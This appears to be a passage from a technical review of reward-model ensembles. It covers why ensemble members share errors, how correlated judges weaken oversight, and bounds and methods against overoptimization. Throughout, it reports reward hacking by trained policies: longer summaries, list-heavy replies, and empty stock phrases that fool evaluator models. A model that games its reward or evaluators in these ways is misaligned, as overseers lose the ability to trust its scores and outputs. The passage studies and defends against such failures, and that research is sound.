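| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

At 770 million parameters, only the ensemble with separate pretraining avoided the decline. At 3 billion, this judge found no decline. But the judge had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen that data, compare answers from policies trained with the largest reward models. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles to single models, but it found more reward hacking, because win rates fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. This suggests that a judge trained on the same labels as the reward models can miss errors that those labels cause.

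The detailed results for reinforcement learning cover the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, but not the minimum, so they don't directly show how worst-case aggregation behaves under the stronger optimizer.

### Five hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained policies' outputs and identified five changes that the ensembles failed to prevent. The ensembles averaged the scores of five separately pretrained reward models, each with 770 million parameters.

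About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data were lists, but after training, about 50% of the chat assistant's replies were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest text that a summary shared with its post, although people had preferred summaries that were only slightly longer and copied only slightly more. Training for factual consistency instead made summaries shorter and left them with fewer numbers.

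The two summarization tasks suggest that the labels strongly influence the shared errors. Reward models built from the same pretrained networks made summaries longer when trained on human preferences and shorter when trained on factual consistency. The lists are harder to explain because the labels did not obviously favor them.

The reward models may be right to give the short summaries high scores for factual consistency, since a vague summary with no figures has little to get wrong. But factual consistency is only part of what people want from a summary, and adding ensemble members trained to measure the same thing can't make up for what the score leaves out.

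Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the other failures to members extrapolating alike. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, where the training data force the members to make fine distinctions. They underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization can move the policy.

Suppose five ensemble members each add a fixed amount to a summary's score for every 100 extra characters: 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.5 points. Between 100 and 400 extra characters, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from 0.9 to 3.6 points, but the lowest score also rises, from 0.6 to 2.4. A worst-case optimizer will therefore keep lengthening the summary even as the members disagree more. Subtracting half the variance from the mean would eventually stop it, but only after nearly 1,100 extra characters. Taking the minimum doesn't correct a flaw that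 every member rewards, even if they disagree about how much to reward it.

For summary length, and for both changes in factual summaries, every member produced a policy with the same flaw when used alone. The evidence is less clear for lists, because only three of the five members produced policies that used them about half the time. Training on the ensemble's mean gave a result similar to those three. Training on the minimum might have given a result closer to the other two, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not report trying it. A policy that uses fewer lists also doesn't prove that its reward model scores them lower, since the policy may have found another way to raise its score.

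### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

Much of the difference between Eisenstein and colleagues' results and the more favorable results of Coste and colleagues comes from the labels. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model, so their reward models could go wrong because they were small, had limited data or had learned from randomly flipped labels. Each of these problems can lead different members to make different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, so their reward models could also learn habits that people would not endorse on reflection.

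The two teams also optimized differently. Eisenstein and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 20,000 steps on both preference tasks and trained a separate policy for each strength of the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues' main runs had 3,000 steps, and they tracked the score and the KL divergence during training. Eisenstein and colleagues objected to this method because a policy in the middle of training may not yet have the highest reward possible at that KL divergence from the starting model. In best-of-n, however, Coste and colleagues searched more answers, up to 12,500 compared with at most 64 for Eisenstein and colleagues.

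The gold model let Coste and colleagues measure exactly how well a cautious ensemble removes errors caused by scarce or noisy data. Eisenstein and colleagues had to rely on other language models as judges, but, unlike Coste and colleagues, they could find flaws in real preference data and count them in the policy's answers. In both studies, conservative rules had their largest advantage over the mean with small reward models, where random errors are larger.

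### Disagreement as a warning

If ensemble members share errors, their disagreement is a poor guide to where they are wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) measured how poorly disagreement predicted the members' errors. They fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained language model on human comparisons of summaries, giving each member a different randomly initialized final layer and its own random half of the data.

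The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so summaries it gave a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. But the members' disagreement did not help much in choosing new comparisons to label. Gleave and Irving trained models on 4,096 comparisons, choosing each from 16 random candidates by how much the members disagreed about it. These models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

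To find out why, they trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset and used its predictions to label data for the ensemble, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison and could calculate the ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between that error and the members' disagreement was about 0.25 with three members. It rose to at most 0.36 with 42 members, where disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error. Most large errors therefore occurred without correspondingly large disagreement.

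Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works with little data because it stays close to that model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They proposed training several smaller language models from scratch, which is essentially what Eisenstein and colleagues later did. Gleave and Irving also extrapolated that an ensemble of thousands of members might give adequate uncertainty estimates. Their experiments covered only summarization, and they warned that results might differ on other tasks.

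Later work is more encouraging about ordinary test data. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) reported that reward predictions with low uncertainty were far more reliable than the rest. Their models estimate both the randomness in human preferences and the disagreement within an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models and found that model size and initialization had the most meaningful effect on performance. It concluded that most earlier studies could have benefited from different design choices. Neither result settles what happens under optimization, which searches for answers that every member scores highly, where agreement is least reassuring.

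### Models from different companies

T5 models with different seeds still share an architecture and a source of training text. Studies since 2025 have found that models from different companies also make overlapping errors. These studies measure correlation on fixed sets of questions, without using an optimizer to find mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate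 models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Shared mistakes are still a problem when the models act as judges, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason.

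Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% without any shared weakness. The basic measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

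where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed match and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the match expected from independent models. If the two models match on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-form answers from a set of 39 models, without access to the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model right 71% of the time and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model right 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their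 capabilities increase.

Comparing pairs of models reveals little about a whole panel, so *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examined nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. On 1,000 items, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The panel's effective number of members was only 2.2, meaning that the nine judges were as informative as 2.2 independent ones.

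Requiring every judge to agree is closer to worst-case aggregation than a majority vote is. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. This is lower than the majority vote's 28% error rate on all items, but independent judges would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time. On 22 more items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two incorrect labels. Requiring unanimity would catch those 22 errors but not the other 29.

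Choosing judges from different families did not make their errors independent. The three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors each combined judges from different companies, and the correlation was highest between Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9, as did asking the judges to reason step by step. On RewardBench, which tests choosing the better of two answers, a task similar to what reward models do, the effective number was 2.0.

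Some items in Kohli's data are ambiguous, so the majority label isn't always the only reasonable answer. But on 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.7.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a pool fails on the same question. The pool contained 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the questions in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Neither voting nor any other method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those questions. The shared failure rate was 7.9% on programming tasks and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options.

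The mathematics figure comes from only 17 questions, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%. A few errors in the answer key would noticeably change the figure.

Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, three models might answer four equally common types of question. In one case, all three fail on the first type, and a different one fails alone on each of the other types. In another case, none fails on the first type, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both cases, each model is wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, but all three fail together on 25% of questions in the first case and never in the second. For the 67 real models, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on 2.3% of the mathematics questions,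 less than half the observed rate.

Models that all fail a problem may not all approve the same bad answer. Sixty-seven models can give 67 different wrong answers, and each might reject the others' answers when judging them. The results from Kim and colleagues and from Kohli are more relevant to a veto because they count cases in which models chose the same wrong answer. They still don't show how often an optimizer would find such answers. A shared error on 5% of ordinary questions might be hard to exploit, while one that never appears in a test set might be easy to reach through training.

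### Optimizing against several evaluators

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested exploitation directly by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, without using the correct answers. After each attempt, an evaluator was given the problem and solution and asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". The policy served as its own evaluator at first, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching a policy trained with the correct answers.

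When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became full of stock phrases claiming that theirs was the only logical conclusion, or repeatedly stated the final answer, and the evaluator accepted them.

The next experiment used four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average of their four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy eventually fell again while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to produce patterns of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

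This is an average of logarithms, not a minimum, but it gives a doubtful evaluator more influence than an average of probabilities would. If three evaluators give "Yes" a 90% chance and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 29%. The policy still got past this partial veto. A minimum would have been stricter and might have blocked some of the patterns, since they worked on "most" evaluators, not all. Rentschler and Roberts did not test a minimum. The SmolLM model was also a weak choice as one of the four evaluators, because accuracy had already started to decline when it was the only evaluator.

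*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* does test the minimum, but with best-of-32 selection instead of reinforcement learning. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, and five reward models and judges scored them. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the mean of all five for 12 and the minimum for 13. Random picks would have been correct for about four. Combining judges helped, but the minimum and the mean were statistically indistinguishable, and both missed about 70% of the problems that had a correct answer available. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the result may not carry over to better models.

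Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimize the minimum score across an ensemble of reward models, and the method didn't work. But the reward models were all trained on labels from one gold model, so the result doesn't show how a minimum over evaluators from different families would perform against the same optimizer.

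## How much a shared error limits an ensemble

Members that share some of their errors can still correct the rest of each other's mistakes. A simple model shows how much this helps and when adding members stops being useful. Suppose an ensemble has $J$ members, and write the score that member $j$ gives an answer $x$ as

$$r_j(x) = R^*(x) + b(x) + u_j(x)$$

Here $R^*(x)$ is the true reward, $b(x)$ is the error that the members share, and $u_j(x)$ is member $j$'s own error. If five members learned from the same labels to overrate a padded answer by 1 point, $b$ is 1 for that answer, and any differences between their scores come from $u_j$.

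Assume for now that both kinds of error average zero over the answers a policy generates, that they are independent of each other, and that each member's total error has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of that variance that comes from the shared error. Then $\rho$ is the correlation between any two members' errors, because their errors share only $b$.

### The effective number of members

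Averaging the scores divides the variance of the members' own errors by $J$ and leaves the shared error untouched. The variance of the mean's error is therefore

$$v = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/J$. The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

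$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in 1965 for samples of people who resemble each other. As $J$ grows, $J_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation $\rho$ | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |

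If the members' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging five members reduces the standard deviation of the error by 18%, and averaging any number reduces it by at most 23%. Averaging five members with independent errors would reduce it by 55%.

The nine judges that Kohli tested had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, the effective number of judges cannot exceed about 2.6, however many are added. Five of the judges gave an effective number of 1.96 on average, and all nine gave 2.18. Better weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the weights were based on the correct answers.

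Newer and more accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. In one panel, training a second copy of a judge with a different seed raised the equivalent number of independent judges by only 0.11.

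A larger effective number doesn't always mean better decisions. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open-weight ones, whose errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the frontier judges. This raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number is measured relative to the panel's average member, and the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time.

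The formula also depends only on the average correlation, which can hide how errors are distributed. In some of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, errors concentrated in a few judges made majority decisions less reliable even as the measured correlation fell. A veto fails only when every member is wrong, and Chen showed that pairwise correlations don't determine how often that happens.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

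Disagreement among the members reflects only their own errors. If disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their mean, its expected value is $\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$, which doesn't depend on $b$. Here are three ensembles of five:

| Variance of own errors | Variance of shared error | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
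| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 0.32 | 9.68 |

The members disagree equally in all three cases, but the variance of the mean's error is over a hundred times as large in the last as in the first.

One might hope to find the shared error by some other analysis of the scores. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without outside information or further assumptions. Take any function $h(x)$ that averages zero over the policy's answers. Add it to the true reward and subtract it from every member's error:

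$$\big(R^*(x) + h(x)\big) + \big(b(x) - h(x)\big) + u_j(x) = r_j(x)$$

Every score stays the same, so anything computed from the scores stays the same too.

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, one padded and one plain, and every ensemble member scores the padded answer 3 and the plain one 2. If the true rewards are 3 and 2, the members are right. If they are 2 and 3, every member overrates the padded answer by 1, underrates the plain one by 1, and ranks the worse answer higher. More members of the same kind would give the same scores in both cases, so no rule for combining the scores can distinguish the cases.

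An assumption about how quality and shared errors differ can supply the missing information. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats judges' scores as the result of several hidden factors, such as an answer's quality and a shared preference for long answers. The method estimates these factors without labels and usually assumes that quality is the one causing the most shared variation in the judges' scores. On 12 public benchmarks, it reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8% compared with other methods. But if the preference for long answers affected the scores more than quality did, the method would treat that preference as quality. For cases where the assumption may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor.

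If the members are compared with a stronger model, any error in that model appears in every member's measured error, so it looks like a shared error even if it has nothing to do with the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab simulated four members whose mean had an error variance of 0.625. Measuring it against a reference with an error variance of 1 gave 1.63. They corrected this by using two references with independent errors and calculating the covariance between the members' deviations from each, which gave 0.62.

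A reference with the same shared error as the members causes the opposite problem. If the reference's score is $R^*(x) + b(x)$, subtracting it from a member's score cancels the shared error and leaves only $u_j(x)$. Gold models trained on the same preference data as the proxies may well share their error. Any single real reference is also hard to trust. The scores of two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no answer key could show which model was better.

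### How much error a search can exploit

The variance of the mean's error understates the danger because an optimizer such as best-of-n, which picks one of $K$ candidates, often picks an answer that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound how much the ensemble overrates the chosen answer on average, assuming that the errors average zero and are no more prone to extreme values than normally distributed errors with variance $v$.

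If $e_k$ is the mean's error on answer $k$, then for any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k e_k\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda e_k}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k e_k\Big] \le \sqrt{2\,v\,\log K}$$

The bound on the largest error also applies to the error on the chosen answer, which can't be larger. If the ensemble overrates every answer to a prompt by the same constant, that constant adds to the total error but doesn't affect the choice. For an answer to be chosen over the best one, its error must exceed the best answer's error by at least the difference between their true rewards. The chosen answer's true reward therefore falls short of the best available by at most the gap between the largest and smallest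 errors, which is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average.

The table applies the bound to best-of-16. The last two columns are calculated for the case where the true rewards and the errors are independent and normally distributed, both with variance $\sigma^2$. Their values are in units of $\sigma$, and the average answer has a true reward of zero.

| Ensemble | Bound on overrating | Expected overrating | True reward of chosen answer |
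|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 2.35 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five members, $\rho = 0.6$ | 1.94 | 0.93 | 1.36 |
| Unlimited members, $\rho = 0.6$ | 1.82 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Five independent members | 1.05 | 0.32 | 1.61 |

A perfect judge would choose answers with an average true reward of 1.77. Five correlated members achieve about 20% of the possible improvement over a single member, while five independent members achieve about 70%.

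The bound grows slowly with the number of answers searched. For five independent members, it reaches 1.94 at about 12,500 answers, the largest search that Coste and colleagues ran. For five members with a correlation of 0.6, it reaches 1.94 at 16 answers. By this measure, the correlation reduces the ensemble's protection as much as searching nearly 800 times as many answers would.

Both calculations assume that the policy keeps drawing answers from a distribution over which the errors average zero. This is reasonable for best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The theorem also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given the search's history. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition. If all members overrate long answers and training makes answers longer, the average error rises above zero and the bound no longer applies.

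### The minimum against the mean

Worst-case aggregation doesn't remove the shared error either, because the lowest score is

$$\min_j r_j(x) = R^*(x) + b(x) + \min_j u_j(x)$$

In the model above, with normally distributed errors, the minimum of five members with a correlation of 0.6 is on average $0.74\sigma$ below the true reward. This shift is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is chosen. The choice is affected by how much the error varies from answer to answer. The minimum's error has a variance of $0.78\sigma^2$, compared with $0.68\sigma^2$ for the mean, because the minimum uses only one member's score while the mean uses all five. In the best-of-16 example, choosing by the minimum would give an average true reward of about $1.32\sigma$, compared with $1.36\sigma$ for the mean.

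These figures come from a calculation with idealized errors, not an experiment. By this calculation, the minimum needs more than random error to be useful. It can help when the members disagree more about some answers than about others. Suppose the standard deviation of the members' own errors is 0.2 for familiar answers and 1 for unfamiliar ones. The minimum of five then lowers familiar answers by 0.23 on average and unfamiliar ones by 1.16. A search by the mean score tends to pick unfamiliar answers because their errors vary more, and the extra penalty counteracts this. The mean minus the standard deviation behaves similarly, lowering all answers by about the same amount when the members' spread is constant and unfamiliar answers by more when their spread is larger.

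The lower-bound condition requires that, for each answer, at least one member doesn't overrate it. This condition also fails more often when the members' errors are correlated. If each of five members has a 50% chance of overrating a given answer, all five overrate it about 3% of the time when their errors are independent and about 20% of the time when the errors have a correlation of 0.6.

A hundred members with the same correlation would bring this back down to about 3%. But the minimum would be $1.59\sigma$ below the true reward on average, and its error would still have a variance of about $0.67\sigma^2$, only slightly lower than for the mean of five members. The extra members make the lower bound valid more often mainly by lowering every score, which does little to help the optimizer choose among options.

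### What an audit of real reward models found

Afrin and Shihab also measured these quantities with real reward models. In one audit, two small language models generated up to 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts, and ensembles of up to four reward models from three model families chose among them. A Llama-family reward model outside the ensembles served as the reference. The effective number for the ensemble of four was 1.56 with one generator and 1.49 with the other.

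Compared with a single model, the ensemble of four overrated its chosen answers by much less, but the answers themselves improved only modestly:

| Generator | Overrating, one model | Overrating, four | Shortfall from best answer, one model | Shortfall, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The worked example above shows the same pattern. But the audit tested only one ensemble of four and one single model, so some of the difference may come from the particular models used. Errors in the reference model may also have made the members' errors look more correlated than they were.

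The second audit, the GSM8K test described in the previous section, avoided both problems because a program can check the answers and the audit covered every possible combination of the five reward models. Ensembles of all five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). They also overrated their choices by 0.107 less, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1.

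The minimum picked one more correct answer than the mean on the 120 test prompts, and no other rule for combining the scores did better than the minimum. The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation matched the minimum, as did a mean weighted using the members' estimated error covariances. CARE picked one fewer correct answer than the plain mean. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the audit could easily have missed a small advantage for any of these rules. It also covered only one generator and one task.

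In the same audit, Afrin and Shihab derived a certificate that uses measured errors to bound how much an ensemble can overrate its choice, without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. They tested it on 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and search size, using 80 pairs of answers to estimate the variance. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for having so few pairs was 0.61. Every bound equaled the maximum the scoring scale allowed, so none was informative. They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

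### A theorem that ensembles reach the true reward

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a much more optimistic result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. When the best possible policy under a KL penalty is optimized for the mean of $J$ reward models, the gap between its true reward and that of a policy optimized for the true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{J}$.

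The proof has two steps. First, it shows that the gap is at most a constant times the typical size of the mean reward's error on the starting model's answers. Then it calculates the error's average square. If $\Delta_i$ is the error of member $i$, this is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \Delta_j]$$

The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution whose mean equals the true reward for every answer. This makes the terms with $i \ne j$ zero. The $J$ remaining terms give $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_1^2]/J$, and taking the square root gives the $1/\sqrt{J}$.

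With a shared error, each term with $i \ne j$ equals $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$ instead of zero, and the total becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[b^2] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}$$

The first term doesn't shrink as members are added, so with $\rho = 0.6$ the bound on the gap never falls below 77% of its value for a single member.

It is fairly realistic to assume that reward models trained with different seeds are independent draws, but doubtful that their average equals the true reward. If the labelers favored long answers, the models would vary independently around a reward that also favors long answers, and a larger ensemble would get closer to that reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that they assume unbiased reward models, and they leave systematic bias to future work.

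The constant in the bound also grows quickly as the KL penalty gets weaker. If all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$ and the penalty has strength $\lambda$, the proof gives a factor of $e^{2B/\lambda}/\lambda$. For rewards between −1 and 1, this is about 7 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 5 billion when $\lambda = 0.1$. The theorem therefore guarantees little for an ensemble of practical size under strong optimization, even if its members are unbiased.

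Even unlimited, perfectly accurate preference labels don't guarantee an unbiased reward model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of labelers who compare helpful answers with each other and refusals with each other, but never a helpful answer with a refusal. Adding 10 points to every helpful answer and subtracting 10 from every refusal doesn't change the predicted preference for any pair they compare, so the reward model can fit the data perfectly and still be badly wrong about whether to refuse. Averaging an ensemble may cancel some of this error if each member's random seed determines how it ranks the two groups, but if the ranking comes from a pretrained model that all the members share, they will all make the same mistake.

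## Methods for cases where every member is wrong

When every member of an ensemble overrates the same answer, developers can't detect the mistake from the scores and need information from another source. The easiest source to use is the starting model, because reward models usually make fewer mistakes on the ordinary answers it gives. Developers therefore use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model.

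### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this protection depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. The learned score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Financial returns are an example of a heavy-tailed distribution, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

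If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn a huge average score at almost no KL cost. It answers as the starting model would nearly all the time, and very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous error. Suppose the policy raises the share of answers scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. Those answers add at least about $c$ to the average score, and the KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

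The table takes $c = 10$ and compares a heavy tail, $P(U>t) = 1/t^3$, with an exponential tail, $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above $t$ | KL in nats, heavy tail | KL in nats, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy gains more than 10 points of proxy reward with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats from the starting model. It behaves like the starting model on 99,999 answers out of 100,000, so its true reward hardly changes. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because the policy can switch to an even rarer answer with a larger reward error. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the training details.

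If the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, the result reverses. Weakening the penalty then raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was very unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

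Light tails alone don't make the KL penalty sufficient. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization in their experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on the true reward. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Answers whose true reward is within one point of the average have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large errors.

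A bounded score rules out the heavy-tailed exploit but can introduce a different error. For example, a trading system trained on clipped profits is penalized no more for a loss far beyond the clipping point than for a loss at that point.

### Staying within the reward model's training data

The KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, but a reward model is reliable near its own training data, which may cover a different region. Dai and colleagues measure that region directly by giving the reward model a second output, which learns to predict the next token in the preference data. A token is "supported" if the preference data could have contained it at that point.

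During reinforcement learning, a value network estimates the final score that each next token will lead to. Dai and colleagues leave its training target unchanged for supported tokens and replace it with the lowest possible value for unsupported ones. Suppose an unfinished answer can continue in a familiar way that leads to a score of 2, or in an unfamiliar way that the reward model scores at 5. Ordinary training favors the unfamiliar continuation. The changed target gives it, say, −10 and leaves the familiar one at 2.

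Dai and colleagues prove that the policy then improves steadily until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. The proof counts a token as supported if its probability is above zero. A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice the method needs a higher cut-off.

To test whether support predicts reliability, they compared the policy's answers with the starting model's answers to the same prompts, treating the gold model's scores as the truth. The proxy reward model picked the better answer 75.9% of the time when all the policy's tokens were supported, and 58.1% of the time when some weren't. Unsupported tokens became much more common as the other methods overoptimized, but stayed rare with the new target. The method also avoided overoptimization at KL distances where a KL penalty had already failed at every strength they tried.

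The preference data still limit the method. If labelers preferred padded answers, padding is supported, and the changed target doesn't correct for it. The proxy was wrong on about a quarter of the comparisons even with full support. The policy also can't use a good answer unlike any in the data, and Dai and colleagues note that some new prompts may have no supported answers.

### A worst case over every reward with a given correlation

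An adversary that only reweights the members' scores, as in the formula of Hahami and colleagues, can't give a low score to an answer that every member overrates, but an adversary that chooses from a larger set of possible rewards can. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function whose correlation with the learned one is $r$, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set.

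They measure the correlation on the behavior of a reference policy, such as the starting model, and scale all rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 there. Every reward in the set then has the form

$$R = r\,R_{\text{proxy}} + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;Z$$

where $Z$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses $Z$.

Let $L$ be the ratio of how often the new policy reaches a given situation and action to how often the reference policy does. The χ² divergence is the average of $(L-1)^2$ under the reference policy. Let $m$ be the new policy's average proxy reward. Part of the change in behavior follows the proxy, and that part accounts for $m^2$ of the χ² divergence. The rest has size $\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$, and the worst $Z$ is the one that penalizes exactly this remainder. The policy therefore maximizes

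$$r\,m \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

If the true reward is in the set, this is a lower bound on the policy's improvement over the reference, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. For $m = 2$ and $\chi^2 = 13$, the bound is 0.49 with $r = 0.9$ and −0.74 with $r = 0.7$, and it is positive only when $r$ is above about 0.83.

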